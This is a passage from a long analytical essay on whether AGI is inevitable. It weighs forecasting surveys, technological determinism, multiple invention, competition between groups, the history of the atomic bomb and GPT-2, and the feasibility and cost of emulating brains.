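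That earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), received replies from 170 of 549 people in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also selected which research approaches might contribute to it. In the results published by PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI whose participants were among those polled, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That suggests deep scepticism, though it isn't quite a forecast that nobody will ever build such a machine.

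Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, which kept the sceptics in the calculation. Their survey, like the others, shows that most experts expect AGI or something like it, but none of these surveys measures how many experts today think it will never come. Researchers who answered "never" before modern language models existed might answer differently now.

### Whether a claim without a date can be wrong

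No number of years without AGI can refute the claim that it will come eventually, because it could still come later. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that no finite search can refute a claim that something exists, without specifying a place or time. Finding one white raven would prove that white ravens exist, but finding only black ones, however many, wouldn't rule them out.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago makes this objection to Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and argues that the course of technology is largely fixed. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. A determinist could answer that Mexico uses wheels widely now, so critics should consider a longer period. Drago calls that answer "unfalsifiable", and he is right that an explanation tells us very little if its defenders can always extend the deadline.

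The trajectory argument is in a somewhat better position, because evidence can make its premises more or less likely. Centuries of well-funded failure would count against it, and so would a ban that survived several wars and changes of government. Neither would strictly refute it. But if a believer put the hazard at a steady 1% a year, 500 years without AGI would be an outcome with less than a 1% chance, which the believer would have to explain. Drago's criticism is deserved when a believer refuses to name any hazard, since no length of failure would then need explaining.

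Other predictions without dates vary in the same way. Nobody can say when the next great earthquake on California's San Andreas Fault will come, but geologists know the mechanism and can estimate a rate from past ruptures, so it is reasonable to expect one. Karl Marx predicted a workers' revolution, but the mechanism was disputed, there was no rate, and his followers could always say that conditions were not yet ripe. AGI falls between the two. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, and AI is measurably improving, but AGI has never been built before, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

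Adding a date doesn't guarantee a testable prediction either. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) observes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a commentary on a Korean site, that it is the only one without a definition. The report grades its own forecasts, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Nobody will be able to grade "AGI 2027" fairly without a definition of AGI.

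### From "eventually" to "soon"

The trajectory argument's conclusion is only that AGI will come eventually, which Lovely concedes nobody can rule out. He objects to the message "AGI is imminent. Resistance is futile." Neither part of that message follows from the claim that AGI will come eventually.

At a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, AGI is certain in the long run and has an even chance of arriving within 35 years. If regulation cut the rate to 0.5%, AGI would still be certain in the long run, but it would take 139 years to reach an even chance. The regulation would give people about another century to prepare, a benefit we would miss if we looked only at whether AGI eventually arrives.

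This is why the date matters so much to Lovely. He argues that laboratories in a fierce race leave out precautions that their own safety teams want, because testing is expensive and delays products. More time would help only if people used it well. Lovely also gives evidence that timing depends on choices. Enough computing power to train GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had existed for more than a decade before anyone did so, because people didn't know whether it was worth doing. Choices may affect timing less now that companies know such models are valuable, but companies are spending large sums to go faster, which implies that they think they can still change the date.

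Resistance might still be futile if the pressures towards AGI were strong enough. But that would be a separate claim about present-day politics, and it needs present-day evidence, which an argument that holds over thousands of years cannot provide.

### Whatever people do, or because of what they do

The belief that an inevitable outcome makes effort pointless is ancient. Cicero, in *On Fate*, reports what Greek philosophers called the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, calling one won't change that. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

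The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this conclusion. He argued that some events are "co-fated", meaning that fate includes the steps that lead to them. Laius could not be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he slept with a woman. Similarly, a patient may be fated to call the doctor and recover as a result. The idle argument fails because "this will happen" does not imply "this will happen whatever anyone does".

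AGI will arrive only if people build it, which would take engineers, factories and a great deal of money. If it is inevitable, that is because enough people will choose to build it. The trajectory argument's premise that no refusal lasts forever is a prediction about those choices, and it doesn't make them ineffective. But defenders of the argument have a stronger reply than the patient in Cicero's example. They can say that many different choices lead to the same result, just as a patient surrounded by doctors could get the cure from any of them. In that case, one person's refusal might not change the eventual outcome, although everyone's refusal together would.

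Mechanize goes further and says that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". Drago calls this view technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He says the view leaves people "blameless" for what they build. He adds that Marx wrote pamphlets for a revolution he thought inevitable and that Calvin preached constantly, so both behaved as if they were wrong. Chrysippus's reply undermines this last point, since Marx could consistently have thought that the revolution would come partly because of pamphlets like his.

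But the same reply also removes the excuse. If AGI comes because people work on it, those people are among its causes, and a correct prediction that they would do the work doesn't make them any less responsible. Mechanize itself says that people can choose whether to hasten the technology or wait for others, so the company can be responsible for its choice about timing even if it is right about the eventual outcome.

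### "If I don't, someone else will"

An individual developer can offer a narrower excuse, that refusing would make no difference because a competitor would do the same work. Sometimes this is false. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, recalled in 2024 that Richard Seed, a physicist who planned to clone a human being, had said almost exactly this in *WIRED* in 1998. Neither Seed nor anyone else went on to clone one. Believing that a rival is racing can also start a race. The United States, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, had mistakenly believed that Germany was ahead. According to the historian Philip Zelikow, whom Lovely quotes, it is unclear when, or possibly even if, anyone would have built the bomb if the United States had not done so then.

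With several well-funded companies now competing to build AGI, the excuse is more plausible than it was for Seed. Even then, it usually shows only that refusing would not prevent AGI, and refusing might still delay it. If five independent teams each have a 1% chance a year of succeeding, the average wait is about 20 years. If one team stops, it is about 25. The delay would be shorter if that team's staff joined its rivals than if they left the field. Drago argues that skilled researchers are the main bottleneck, citing a billion dollars that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher, who turned it down. Drago has an interest here because he co-founded a company that competes for the same people, but offers of that size are hard to explain if researchers are easy to replace.

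The excuse also can't work for everyone at once. Each of the five teams may be right that the other four will continue, but that doesn't mean AGI would come if all five stopped. So each team has a reason to seek an agreement with the others rather than stop alone.

A more careful version of the argument is that someone else would build AGI less responsibly. Lovely describes this reasoning as common inside AI laboratories. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them and learns that if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply take the job would leave something out, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do. Someone who cares only about results may disagree. But anyone who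 makes the argument from responsible development assumes that who builds AGI matters. They therefore can't also claim that nothing depends on individual choices, and they need evidence that the developer is more careful than the alternative.

### Whether inevitability avoids the question of what is desirable

Karpf thinks that advocates of human cloning never had a convincing case for it, and that calling it inevitable was a "rhetorical dodge" that changed the question from "if" to "when". He sees the same move in Sam Altman's assurances that AGI is nearly certain, and wants Altman to explain why it is desirable. Lovely adds that large majorities of Americans have said no the few times pollsters have asked whether they want superhuman AI. He thinks talk of inevitability lets supporters of superhuman AI avoid a public argument they would lose.

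This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats "it will happen" as a reason to help it happen, because whether AGI is coming is a separate question from whether it would be good. But it doesn't apply to everyone who believes AGI is inevitable. Mechanize explicitly argues that full automation is desirable, as Drago's own summary of its position shows. Sam Harris was warning about the danger when he argued that people will keep improving their machines, and the forum commenter did not recommend AGI.

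A speaker's motives also don't determine whether the prediction is true. An executive who profits from the belief that AGI is inevitable may still be right, just as an insurance salesman may be right about the risk of fire. But the financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the executive's word.

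## Whether every possible technology gets developed

Premise 3 holds that development that continues long enough yields every reproducible capability that enough people want. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives, more than choices, determine which technologies appear and in what order. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent case for this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, the company that Luke Drago criticises, so they sell the automation they call inevitable, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their historical evidence is still worth considering.

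The essay makes three claims of different strength:

- Fixed order: people will develop roughly the same technologies, "in roughly the same order", whatever they choose now.
- Fixed destination: choices affect when technologies arrive but not whether they do. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot keep from the valley floor.
- Decisive technologies: people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They can forgo weaker ones, such as nuclear power, which has substitutes, or human cloning, which would take decades to pay off.

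Premise 3 is a version of the fixed destination. The trajectory argument doesn't require a fixed order, and because it concerns a single technology, it could rest on the claim about decisive technologies instead, provided that AGI is decisive and engineers can build it.

### Inventions made more than once

Barnett and colleagues describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before people learned to grind lenses. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, because independent inventors so often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, the method still used today. Hans von Ohain reportedly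 ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran his in Britain. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones.

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, in a paper titled *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Another sociologist, Robert Merton (1963), called such cases "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* and thought there were thousands. He inferred that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

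Barnett and colleagues say much less about attention than Merton does. They write that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" when the conditions are in place, but Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, a problem telegraph companies would pay to solve. Premise 3 is closer to Merton's view because it covers only capabilities that enough people want.

Multiples, in which several people independently invent the same thing, are good evidence that no individual inventor is indispensable. If Hall had died young, we would still have cheap aluminium, because Héroult found the same process. Multiples are weaker evidence that the conditions for an invention had to arise. Merton took them to show that scientists who work far apart respond to the same social and intellectual forces. Hall and Héroult drew on the same published chemistry, so their case is little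 evidence of what would have happened without that chemistry.

### What a list of inventions leaves out

Ogburn and Thomas's list includes only things that people invented, so a possible technology that nobody invented could not appear on it. Because of this selection effect, we can't infer from even a very long list of multiples what share of possible technologies people eventually invent.

A hypothetical case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of a thousand possible inventions are easy and half are hard. Over a century, an average of three people independently invent each easy one, and an average of 0.1 invent each hard one. If inventors succeed at random and independently, the chance that nobody finds an invention with an average of m inventors is exp(−m), so people will find about 475 of the easy inventions and 48 of the hard ones. Of those 523 inventions, 77% will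 have more than one inventor. A historian of this world could correctly report that multiple invention is normal, even though nobody found the other 477 inventions, nearly all of them hard.

After thirty centuries at the same rate, each hard invention would have attracted an average of three inventors too, and people would have found about 95% of those inventions. But a determinist can't assume the rate would last that long, because part of establishing premise 3 is showing that people will keep looking and keep getting closer.

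The work of the English scientist Henry Cavendish is a fairer test. He left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810, and later scientists made them again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts in a discussion of Merton. We would know of these findings even if no one had repeated them, so the sample isn't limited to discoveries made more than once. But it includes only what one man could discover with the equipment of his time, and AGI may not be that kind of problem.

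### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, professional armies and bureaucracies that collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues liken this to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but have the same camera-like design, and conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

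This comparison is better evidence than the multiples, because the Aztecs could not have read Spanish books. But there are very few such comparisons. Europe, Asia and North Africa exchanged inventions for millennia, so their societies don't count as separate trials. The concept of zero, another of the essay's examples, reached Spain from India through Arabic mathematics. The comparison is also selective, because it focuses on similarities.

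Drago picks out the differences, starting with Mesoamerica, where people put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Maya had paved causeways to push them along, one more than sixty miles long. The Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. The usual explanation may be partly right, since a cart is much less useful without an ox to pull it, but people who understood the wheel still left an obvious use of it undeveloped for centuries.

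Drago also cites techniques that people invented and then lost. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen made a geared device that computed the positions of heavenly bodies, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Engineers have only recently learned how to recreate the highly durable concrete that the Romans made. In large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, people never formed states, but coordinated in other ways.

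These cases are strong evidence against the idea that technologies arrive in a fixed order, or soon after they become possible. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the same technologies eventually get developed, since people did make complex gears again and relearn how to make the concrete. The Spanish conquest ended Mesoamerica's independent development, so we can't know whether the Aztecs would otherwise have had carts by 1900.

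Mexico has wheels today because foreigners brought them, and Drago is right that spreading an invention is different from making one. This distinction matters more for AGI than it did for the wheel, because science is now a single worldwide enterprise. If scientists permanently neglected a technology, no outside civilisation could supply it. But only one group anywhere would need to develop it for everyone to get it.

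### How a neglected technology becomes easy

Bostrom gives a reason to expect that people will eventually obtain even a neglected capability. They might reach it through some other technology, or general advances in instruments and understanding might make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". He also allows that the order of development could vary. In a rerun of history, he suggests, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or there might have been only a slow trickle of invention.

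The blog post *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) puts the same idea in terms of money, arguing that the cost of a new advance falls exponentially, so the advance goes from impossible to inevitable. If a project costs C today, its cost falls at a continuous rate g, and somebody will always be willing to spend B on it, then it becomes affordable after ln(C/B)/g years. At a rate of 10% a year, a project that costs a trillion dollars now would cost a million dollars in about 138 years, which a single rich enthusiast could pay.

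The formula works only while the cost keeps falling. If the cost levelled off at a billion dollars, the enthusiast would never be able to afford it. General progress also doesn't make every technology easier to develop. Two centuries of better steel, for example, would not help someone who lacked a theory of how to build a mind. Bostrom's mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect most neglected technologies to arrive eventually, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one. AGI has an advantage because cheaper computing makes many approaches to it easier to try.

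### Whether the atomic bomb had to happen

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as a true test of human control over technology because no other technology does what they do. This uniqueness also makes them a good test of whether a decisive technology is bound to appear, and Philip Zelikow's doubts about the bomb challenge the view that it is.

There is a good case that the date of the first atomic bomb was a matter of choice. In *FDR and the bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2016) describes how President Roosevelt set up a committee to explore uranium research in 1939, after a letter from Albert Einstein, approved a larger pilot programme in late 1941, and agreed to bring in the US Army Corps of Engineers in mid-1942. A refusal at any of these three points could have left the United States without a bomb in 1945. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) sets out the scientific, engineering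 and political prerequisites for a bomb, with many examples of nations that failed to meet them. According to *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, whenever the Americans had three possible approaches they tried all three at once, and they consistently spent money to save time.

The history of the physics suggests that somebody would have built the atomic bomb sooner or later. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries realised that it might make a bomb possible. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all began research during the war. So the idea was a multiple in Merton's sense, even though only the United States built a bomb before the war ended.

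The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, shows how fast a rival could copy the bomb, but not whether the rival would have invented it on its own. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts had expected the Soviets to need four or five years to match the Americans, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought about twenty. But Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and spies had given them details of the American design.

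If the United States had not built the atomic bomb, another country would probably have built it later. For the bomb never to be built, every powerful state would have had to choose not to build it in every later decade, while the physics was public and the engineering grew cheaper. Zelikow left that possibility open, and nobody can exclude it, but it requires far more conditions to hold than a delay of ten or twenty years does.

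### The computer that could have trained GPT-2

The pseudonymous blogger dynomight did the calculation behind Lovely's point about GPT-2. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the training would have taken about 41 days.

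That figure assumes the machine runs at full speed. At a more realistic quarter of full speed, the job would take about five and a half months, which is still feasible. So the hardware existed, but the other obstacles were larger. Nobody in 2005 had the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, or several of the training methods that OpenAI used. One of dynomight's readers also doubted that enough suitable text existed then, since GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text from more than 8 million documents.

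According to dynomight, people didn't try to build much better language models in the early 2000s because they couldn't see what they would get. Nobody knew how to improve the models much, what that would cost or how good they might become. By contrast, when the United States decided to go to the moon in 1961, engineers understood the physics and everyone understood the prize. Language models improved in small steps, each of which attracted a little more money and talent.

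Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. But what counts as available depends on how much a developer is willing to spend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* examines how large a training run the hardware of 2012 would have allowed. The chips of that year could have trained a model on GPT-4's scale at a much higher cost, The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports.

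Hardware still sets firm limits on when AI can be developed. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) estimates what the computing for a recent Anthropic model would have cost at different dates. In 1946 it would have cost about 70 million times today's world economy. In 2012 it would have cost $12 billion, which a government or a very large company could have afforded, and in 2026 it cost $105 million. MIT FutureTech argues that better algorithms would have come sooner if researchers had had more computing power to test them. Claude Shannon was predicting English text statistically in 1948, and researchers discovered early versions of backpropagation, the standard way to train deep networks, several times before it caught on in the 1980s.

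The cost of hardware determined roughly when language models became possible, and people's beliefs about their value determined how soon afterwards someone built them. For GPT-2 the gap was up to 14 years, which is a long time in politics but hardly weakens the trajectory argument.

Beliefs of this kind can also outlast a collapse. dynomight imagines survivors who rebuild the technology of 2005 after a thousand years, remembering only that 10²¹ operations on large amounts of text produce a useful language model. They would probably build one earlier than we did. If so, the Lemmy commenter's remark about researchers starting again after a thousand years is more plausible now than in 2005, because people now know the method works.

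### Competition as a selector

Most of these examples do not explain why people who would rather not use a technology end up using it. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Responding to the old argument against determinism that technology merely opens a door, he said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

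The mechanism resembles natural selection. If one group adopts a new technology and gains an advantage, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds, most of the surviving groups use the technology, even if most of the original ones didn't want it. The meeting of Cortés and the Aztecs illustrates this better than it illustrates convergence. Whatever the two societies had in common, the Spanish had ships, steel and guns, and the Aztec empire fell within two years of their meeting.

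Dafoe's account applies only where groups compete and the losers can't withdraw. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, observes that the Amish still exist despite the pressures of the modern world. In feudal times, stronger neighbours would have conquered such a community. The Amish can decline modern technology because they live in a state that uses it and protects them, but a country with armed rivals has no such protector.

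Dafoe's mechanism also requires that the advantage be large and go to the group that adopts the technology. An AGI that escaped its developer's control would give the developer no advantage, although rivals might not learn this until they had built their own. Finally, the mechanism requires that competitors be unable to make a binding agreement that they can verify. It explains why refusing a technology is unstable when groups act separately, but leaves open whether they could refuse together.

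Selection can act only on technologies that already exist, because an invention gives nobody an advantage until someone makes it. Competition leads to new inventions when people foresee the advantage and fund the work in advance, as the United States funded the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one. Nobody in 2005 foresaw what language models would be worth, so competition did not speed up their development. Companies and governments now foresee what AGI would be worth, and they are under strong pressure to develop it.

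### How much determinism the argument needs

Drago's best evidence against a fixed order is that people have deliberately brought technologies forward. Governments subsidised renewable energy when it could not compete with coal, and manufacturers cut the cost of the equipment as they made more of it. The United States reached the moon decades before there was any commercial reason to go. AI itself benefited from choices that made little business sense at the time. Google published its research on the transformer, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return.

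All of these choices sped something up, so they don't show that a technology might never arrive, but they do show that people can change which technology comes first. *Water Above the Ocean* adds that even when an outcome is inevitable, people can still decide a great deal about how it happens. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent peacefully and slowly, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

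No one has shown that every possible technology eventually gets developed. The examples offered as support are mostly things that people did invent, and Bostrom's mechanism allows exceptions. Premise 3, which covers every capability that enough people want, is therefore a reasonable expectation but not an established law.

The claim about decisive technologies has better support, because it adds Dafoe's mechanism to Bostrom's. Drago thinks the claim is empty, because Mechanize can call any technology that people develop decisive and say that any they don't develop wasn't important enough. This objection would be fatal if we could only identify decisive technologies afterwards, but we can ask now whether AGI would be decisive, before anyone knows whether it will arrive.

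Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation removes the limit that the number of workers places on output. A better vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but every room still needs a person. If robots do the whole job, a thousand of them can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect the same to hold for almost every job, and they expect any nation that rejects AI to fall far behind.

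Drago answers that AGI may have a substitute. He proposes combining AI that assists people instead of replacing them with narrow systems that are superhuman at one task, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. If this combination were as productive as AGI, competition would not force anyone to build AGI, just as coal and gas made it easy to restrict nuclear power. He concedes that this is "extraordinarily speculative". The combination would also have to stay competitive permanently, and every improvement in the assisting tools would leave less for the person to do and make full replacement a smaller step, which is Bostrom's indirect route. Such a substitute is therefore more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it.

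The trajectory argument therefore has a narrower and stronger premise than the one it started with: if engineers can build AGI and rivals remain free to compete, somebody will eventually build it. Neither multiple discovery nor competition shows whether engineers can build it, since states would compete just as eagerly for a perpetual-motion machine if they thought one could work.

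## The brain as evidence that general intelligence can be built

Unlike perpetual motion, general intelligence already exists, in human brains. Chalmers bases his emulation and evolution arguments on this fact, and both support premise 1, that people can in principle reproduce the brain's general intelligence outside biology.

### The emulation argument

An emulation is a simulation of a brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. The argument has three premises:

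1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. The main objection comes from Cartesian dualists, who believe that something nonphysical affects what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for a nonphysical influence on behaviour, and little reason to think that engineers couldn't emulate such an influence if it existed. Others raise a separate objection, that the brain is physical but does something no computer can do.

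Chalmers supports the second premise by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied this. His objection has some force because quantum mechanics determines only the probabilities of many events, and small differences in a brain could grow until the simulation and the original behaved differently.

However, an emulation doesn't have to match the original that closely. If we could run the same brain twice from the same starting point, random molecular motion might make the two runs diverge, but the person would still behave intelligently in both. Similarly, a climate model can produce realistic winters without predicting the weather on a particular day in 2060. Plotnitsky's objection therefore weakens Chalmers's support for the premise more than the premise itself.

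Plotnitsky also suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate within the centuries Chalmers had in mind. In his reply, Chalmers guessed that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (the changes in connections that allow a brain to learn). He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters and one more for the body and its surroundings, and admitted that these guesses "are not science". The trajectory argument has no deadline, so a much longer delay would not undermine it.

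The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block challenged the third premise by arguing that an emulation might have no mind or real intelligence. Their objection doesn't matter if we define AGI by performance. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made the more practical objection that intelligence depends on having a body. A brain with no senses or limbs would do little useful work, but Chalmers replied that engineers could supply a body and an environment, real or simulated, at extra cost.

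### What engineers would have to do

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and running a model of it.

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which others and through how many synapses (the junctions where signals pass).

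A connectome doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Electron microscopes reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a neuron responds, and nobody has a reliable way to infer them from the wiring. Researchers therefore need recordings from living animals to set a brain model's parameters and to test it. The most complete recording so far covers about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain at once, and most such recordings are too slow to separate individual signals.

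To run the model, engineers choose how much detail to give each neuron, fit the parameters and connect the model to a body. Zanichelli and colleagues call it an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. An emulation would either recall the memory or say that it couldn't. This difference matters to anyone who wants to preserve a particular person, but AGI needs only the ability to do the work.

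### From worms to people

The table shows how far the mapping and modelling have got. It is based on Zanichelli and colleagues' account of the state of the field in 2025, with an updated entry for the fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What simulations have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, for about ten animals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
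| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Control of eye position, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in a female brain; 166,700 in a male brain and nerve cord | Complete | Activity in the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | Patches of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
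| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with about 16,000 cells | Networks near the brain's size, as tests of computing power |

None of these simulations reproduces an animal's full range of behaviour. Most leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits work, and few include realistic learning. Even for the worm, whose wiring biologists first mapped in 1986, researchers don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

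*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, March 2026) makes the boldest claim. It announced that Eon Systems, the company Andregg runs, had used a fly's connectome to control a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". The simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food. The model used only the wiring, the number of synapses in each connection, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time and fires if the total passes a threshold.

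Neuroscientists quickly objected. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* recounts that Eon had joined existing models of the brain and the body, and seemed to have no model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The brain model could at most have chosen the fly's actions, and something other than the mapped wiring had to coordinate its legs. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investor's commentary, says that the 91% refers to a handful of behaviours and that the simulated fly cannot learn, because its connections never change. Even Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

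The fly is still useful evidence. The model's designers did not train the brain's connections to produce these behaviours, yet the wiring and a crude neuron model were enough to activate roughly the right circuits. This suggests that an emulation might not need much of a neuron's internal chemistry, at least for simple, largely inborn responses. The fly is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, which depends on learning.

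In September 2026, an international team filled one of the gaps by publishing the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), and is the largest whole-brain connectome so far. But Nexithon Technologies reports that people have checked the neurons at both ends of only 40.1% of the map's 124.2 million connections.

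Hobbyists soon built demonstrations in which the map played video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player, for example, had been trained too much on a single track to handle others, and made little use of its visual input.

In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Its designers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such imaging can't distinguish single neurons, so even a very accurate twin would predict the brain's activity without copying its wiring.

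### How much computing power a brain needs

Estimates of the computing power differ enormously because nobody knows how much detail matters. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give figures for simulating one neuron in real time. Multiplying them by 86 billion neurons gives a range for the whole human brain:

| Level of detail | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, human brain |
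|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Many separate compartments in each neuron | 1 to 10 billion | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

The highest estimate in the table is ten billion times the lowest. Today's fastest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is enough for every row except the last. An emulation that had to track individual molecules would need far more than any figure in the table.

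Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single advanced AI chip can supply. But the simulation would also need one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. With the same amount of memory per neuron, simulating a human brain would take between one and three petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), spread over thousands of chips that would have to exchange signals constantly.

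These requirements are large, but the world's biggest computers come close to meeting them for moderately detailed neurons. Data about the brain is in shorter supply than computing power. Researchers have already run networks of nearly human size with simplified neurons, but these didn't produce human-like intelligence because they lacked a real person's wiring and the right parameters.

### Physics, engineering and money

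Whether people can emulate a brain is really three questions, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Brains are made of matter, so physics almost certainly allows some kind of matter to be generally intelligent. But brains prove this only for living tissue. Extending the conclusion to machines requires the further claim that intelligence depends on how the parts interact, not on what they are made of. The fly models and the success of artificial neural networks at seeing, speaking and playing games support this claim, but they don't prove it for every human ability.

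It is less clear whether human engineers could emulate a brain. Mapping is the easier part, because dead tissue can be preserved and technicians can take as long as they need to map it. Recording every neuron in a living mammal may never be practical, because of physical limits on getting so many signals out of the brain without harming it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying those rules to mammals. If the rules differ between species, the plan could fail even with a perfect human connectome.

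Nobody can afford to emulate a human brain today. Mapping the first worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 a neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 a neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The images of a human brain would also fill at least two billion terabytes before compression.

The fall from $16,500 to $100 took about four decades, a continuous rate of roughly 13% a year. If that rate continued, mapping a human brain would cost $10 billion in about 50 years. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of worms and fish, so the true starting cost is probably higher, but better software could make the cost fall faster. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the present pace is a poor guide to what a determined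 effort could do.

### The evolution argument

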